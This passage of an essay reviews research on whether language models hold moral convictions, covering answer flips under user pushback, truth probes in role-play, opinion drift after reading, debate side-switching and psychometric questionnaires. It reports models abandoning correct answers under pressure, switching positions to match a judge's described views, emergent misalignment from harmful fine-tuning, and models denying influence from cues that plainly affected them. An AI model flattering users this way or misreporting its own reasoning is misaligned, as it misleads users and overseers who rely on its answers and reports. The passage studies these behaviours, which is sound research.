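Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, found many such cases. Their main model, Qwen3-32B, answered factual and mathematical questions and then faced eight rounds of pushback, which included doubts, appeals to experts and suggested wrong answers. Another copy of the model read only the reasoning and reported which answer the reasoning reached. In one example, the model answered a question about where tonsil tissue is found, and the user asked, "Are you sure?" The model worked through the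 options again and concluded that C was correct, then gave D as its answer.

When the model first abandoned a correct answer, its reasoning still supported that answer in 50.7% of cases on a set of general-knowledge questions. With the separate reasoning step switched off, the figure was 12.8%. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the gap between what the model works out and what it says. Their flip rates suggest a different emphasis. Multiplying the published figures gives the share of initially correct answers that ended in each way:

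| Outcome | Reasoning step off | Reasoning step on |
|---|---|---|
| Answer flipped, reasoning still supported the original | 3.9% | 6.1% |
| Answer flipped, reasoning no longer supported it | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| All flips | 30.1% | 12.0% |

The main effect of reasoning was to prevent most of the flips in which the reasoning also gave way, though it made mismatched cases, in which the final answer departs from the reasoning, somewhat more common. The pattern was the same on a harder set of questions. Reasoning seems to help this model keep correct answers, and a larger share of the remaining flips are mismatched.

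Calling the reasoning a private opinion would be a stretch, because the model has no audience to hide it from. The mismatch between the reasoning and the reply may simply be a failure to carry the conclusion over. The correct letter was usually the most probable one right after the reasoning, and the mismatches were concentrated in rounds where the user had named a wrong letter. The researchers suspect that the user's letter influences the reply as the model writes it.

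The reasoning was also an unreliable record of a settled view. When the researchers had the model rewrite its replies to match its reasoning, the rewrites made more answers wrong than they corrected, because the reasoning under pressure also contained the user's wrong answer. The effect also varied between models. GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar gap, though based on few flips, while Gemma 4 showed little gap when it ran without its built-in reasoning mode.

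The existing results show only that a model's answer sometimes flips without its reasoning changing, and none of the questions were moral. Such persistence could be evidence of a dispositional conviction if a model's reasoning kept condemning an act while its reply gave in, and if the model later acted on that condemnation.

### Defending a claim without representing it as true

A model can also be firm about something it does not otherwise treat as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Sturgeon, Africa and Black had models play historical characters such as Charles Darwin, who would have believed some claims now known to be false. One was that an invisible substance, the luminiferous aether, carries light waves.

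The researchers used three tests. The first was a truth probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, which estimated whether the model represented a statement more like a truth or a falsehood. In the second, they had the model assert a claim, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether it defended the claim. In the third, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim, to see whether the model reasoned from it.

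They compared light training on 300 in-character answers with a longer process that trained a character's outlook more deeply. They also tested emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on other subjects. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B. A shift of 1 on the truth probe would move a claim from the model's typical falsehood to its typical truth.

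| Training | Shift on the truth probe | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light character training | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The deeply trained model defended its false claims at least as often as the misaligned one, although its truth probe moved less than half as far. The comparison is inexact because the misaligned model faced different claims, and the 0.28 figure covers only claims about historical atrocities and the people who committed them. Even so, anyone judging belief by firmness alone would have rated the two models about equal.

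The lightly trained model defended 65% of the true statements that its character would have accepted, but only 14% of the false ones, so it could speak as Darwin and still retract Darwin's mistakes. The probe also weakly predicted which individual claims a model would defend. Sturgeon and colleagues call the combination of these measures "belief", but say they don't mean that a model literally believes anything.

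Their approach is the closest existing template for a test of dispositional conviction, because it tests whether a model's defence of a claim, its later reasoning and its internal representation of the claim agree. However, most of the claims were historical or scientific, and the probe was trained on statements of fact, so it may partly measure how plausible a sentence sounds. Before using the probe on "torture is wrong", researchers would have to show that it can distinguish what a model treats as right from what it treats as likely or familiar.

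### Drift, action and debate

People with stronger moral convictions about an issue also give more stable answers from one week to the next. Similar stability in a model is weak evidence of conviction, because a new conversation normally starts from the same unchanged model. For a model, durability has to mean giving the same verdict after a long stretch of intervening text.

Geng and colleagues tested this with reading as well as debate. After reading long political works, with nobody arguing with them, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to political questions and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. Blanking out the sentences most relevant to a question made no consistent difference in the two models tested this way, so a book's general tone may have mattered more than its arguments. A conviction that yields only to moral reasons should not shift in response to tone. However, the researchers measured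 the shifts immediately after the reading and did not test whether they would fade as the conversation continued.

Each model also had to choose between actions that implied a position, as someone who supports veganism might choose a vegan restaurant. After a debate, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 changed their choice of action about equally often, in 40.0% and 40.6% of cases, although GPT-5 changed its stated position more than twice as often as Claude did. It is hard to say how much of this was persuasion without knowing how often the choices would have changed without a debate. Still, a dispositional conviction should guide both words and actions, and here neither reliably predicted the other.

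Conviction should also motivate people to argue for their own side. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded four models' positions on 300 subjective questions. They kept the 145 questions on which each model's answer stayed the same when the question was reworded, then let the models choose which side to defend before a judge. When the judge was described as holding the opposite view, the models often switched to the judge's side. For example, one model that had put duty ahead of retribution switched after it was told that its judge was vindictive. The models rarely switched when they were given no description of the judge.

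Switching is a sensible way to win, so the models may still have been attached to their first position. But a person with a moral mandate would probably feel some obligation to defend it, and the models' choices gave little sign of such an obligation.

All four models won debates more often when they argued for their original position. This may show attachment to that position, but they would also have won more often, with no extra effort or skill, if the judge usually shared their initial views. The judge was another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it tended to favour the same side of a question whoever argued for it. In debates where both sides wrote at once, about 85% of its verdicts went to the side it picked more often on that question.

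This explanation also fits GPT-5's comparisons of individual arguments, in which it rated those against a model's original position as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a view one rejects may take more elaborate argument, as lying does in people. Alternatively, the models may have argued at least as well for the other side and lost because the judge disagreed with it. Either way, the win rates are weak evidence that models try harder for their own positions.

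### Asking models about their convictions

A model would probably answer the standard questions about moral conviction, but it is hard to know what its answers would measure.

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values, then compared the scores with the models' behaviour on practical tasks. The models wrote reference letters for men and women (sexism), recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users (racism), and gave advice on everyday dilemmas (moral values).

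Most models answered reworded questionnaire items about as consistently as people did, and their scores were related in the expected ways. For instance, models that scored higher on racism tended to score higher on sexism. But many answers changed when the researchers reversed the order of the options, which should not affect a question's meaning. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism questions after this change.

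The scores also failed to predict the models' behavior. Models that scored lower on sexism and racism tended to show more bias in the practical tasks, and the moral scores were at best weakly related to the advice. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but wrote letters for women that emphasized their warmth, a stereotype that can hurt female candidates. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women may trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a letter does not.

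The study did not measure moral conviction. It also compared models with one another, whereas a researcher studying conviction would want to compare one model's answers across issues. A test that can't rank models by sexism might still show that a particular model treats torture as more of a moral matter than tax policy, but that would need to be checked.

A fairly simple check would be to ask a model the standard conviction questions about a hundred verdicts that it gives every time, with the answer options in both orders, and to push back on each verdict in a separate conversation. If the ratings predicted which verdicts the model kept, they would contain information about its firmness beyond what its certainty provides.

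Yu's experiments show that a moral questionnaire can easily give a false impression of depth. Changing the models' internal activity reliably changed their answers, so the answers are connected to something inside the model. But Jung's results suggest that such answers can be poor guides to behaviour, so a model's description of itself can have an internal cause and still be inaccurate.

### The case for dispositional conviction

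Psychologists can't observe a person's conviction directly either. They treat it as real because it helps predict what people do. By the same standard, a model has a dispositional conviction if one of its verdicts shows the whole pattern, whether the pattern came from pretraining, a company's instructions or anything else.

Models show some of the marks of conviction. Claude Sonnet 5 kept most, but not all, of its unanimous verdicts under pushback. Models helped users evade unjust rules nearly six times as often as just ones, and even small models recognised which questions were moral. Sturgeon's experiments show that training can produce a commitment that appears in all three of a model's answers, its later reasoning and its internal activity. Nothing in principle seems to prevent a moral verdict from having the same kind of support.

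The main objection is that these results come from different models and different subjects, whereas saying that a model has conviction implies that the marks occur together. Suppose each of four marks applied to half of a model's verdicts. If the marks were unrelated, only about 6% of the verdicts would have all four (0.5⁴). If they had a common source, as many as 50% could. Separate experiments could not distinguish these cases, because they would find 50% for each mark in both.

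Each result also has an explanation that doesn't require conviction. Safety training could make a model firm on selected subjects, and a model can recognise a moral question without caring about the answer. Some models also adopt an arbitrary position when a prompt calls it theirs, so their apparent loyalty to a view may depend on that label. A separate problem is that Claude Opus 5 kept its verdicts on everyday conduct so uniformly that its firmness can't be used to tell matters of principle from trivial ones.

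The hypothesis that models have dispositional conviction is therefore reasonable, but no study has adequately tested it so far. A study could do so by measuring several marks of conviction on the same set of verdicts.

### The case for felt conviction

People cannot observe each other's sense of obligation, so they infer it from what others say and do, and from the fact that others are built much like themselves. If a model showed the full dispositional pattern, and its reports about which verdicts were binding on it accurately predicted its behaviour, there would be evidence from both its words and its actions. Some philosophers hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in guiding thought and action. On their view, such a model might have a sense of obligation even though it is built very differently from a person.

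Current models don't supply that evidence. They learned to write about duty and guilt from people who feel both, so a model could write "I could never accept this" whether or not it felt anything, and the sentence is weak evidence either way. Models' self-descriptions are also unreliable in related cases. Most of the models that Blandfort and colleagues tested denied that a cue had affected them when it plainly had.

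Some evidence about people also doesn't depend on what they say. For example, people with stronger moral convictions show more bodily arousal. Models have no bodies, but researchers could look for an internal state with a comparable role. This state would have to be active when a model gives verdicts it describes as binding, and strengthening it would have to make those verdicts harder to overturn. It should also appear in models whose developers never trained them to talk about their values. Yu's method of strengthening a direction could be adapted for this purpose, though so far it has changed only questionnaire answers.

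Finding such a state would be strong evidence for something that works like a sense of obligation. Whether the model also *experienced* it would depend on what consciousness requires, which philosophers and scientists have not agreed on. The lack of evidence for felt conviction is not good evidence against it, because these experiments were not designed to detect feelings and would give the same results whether or not a model felt bound by its verdicts.
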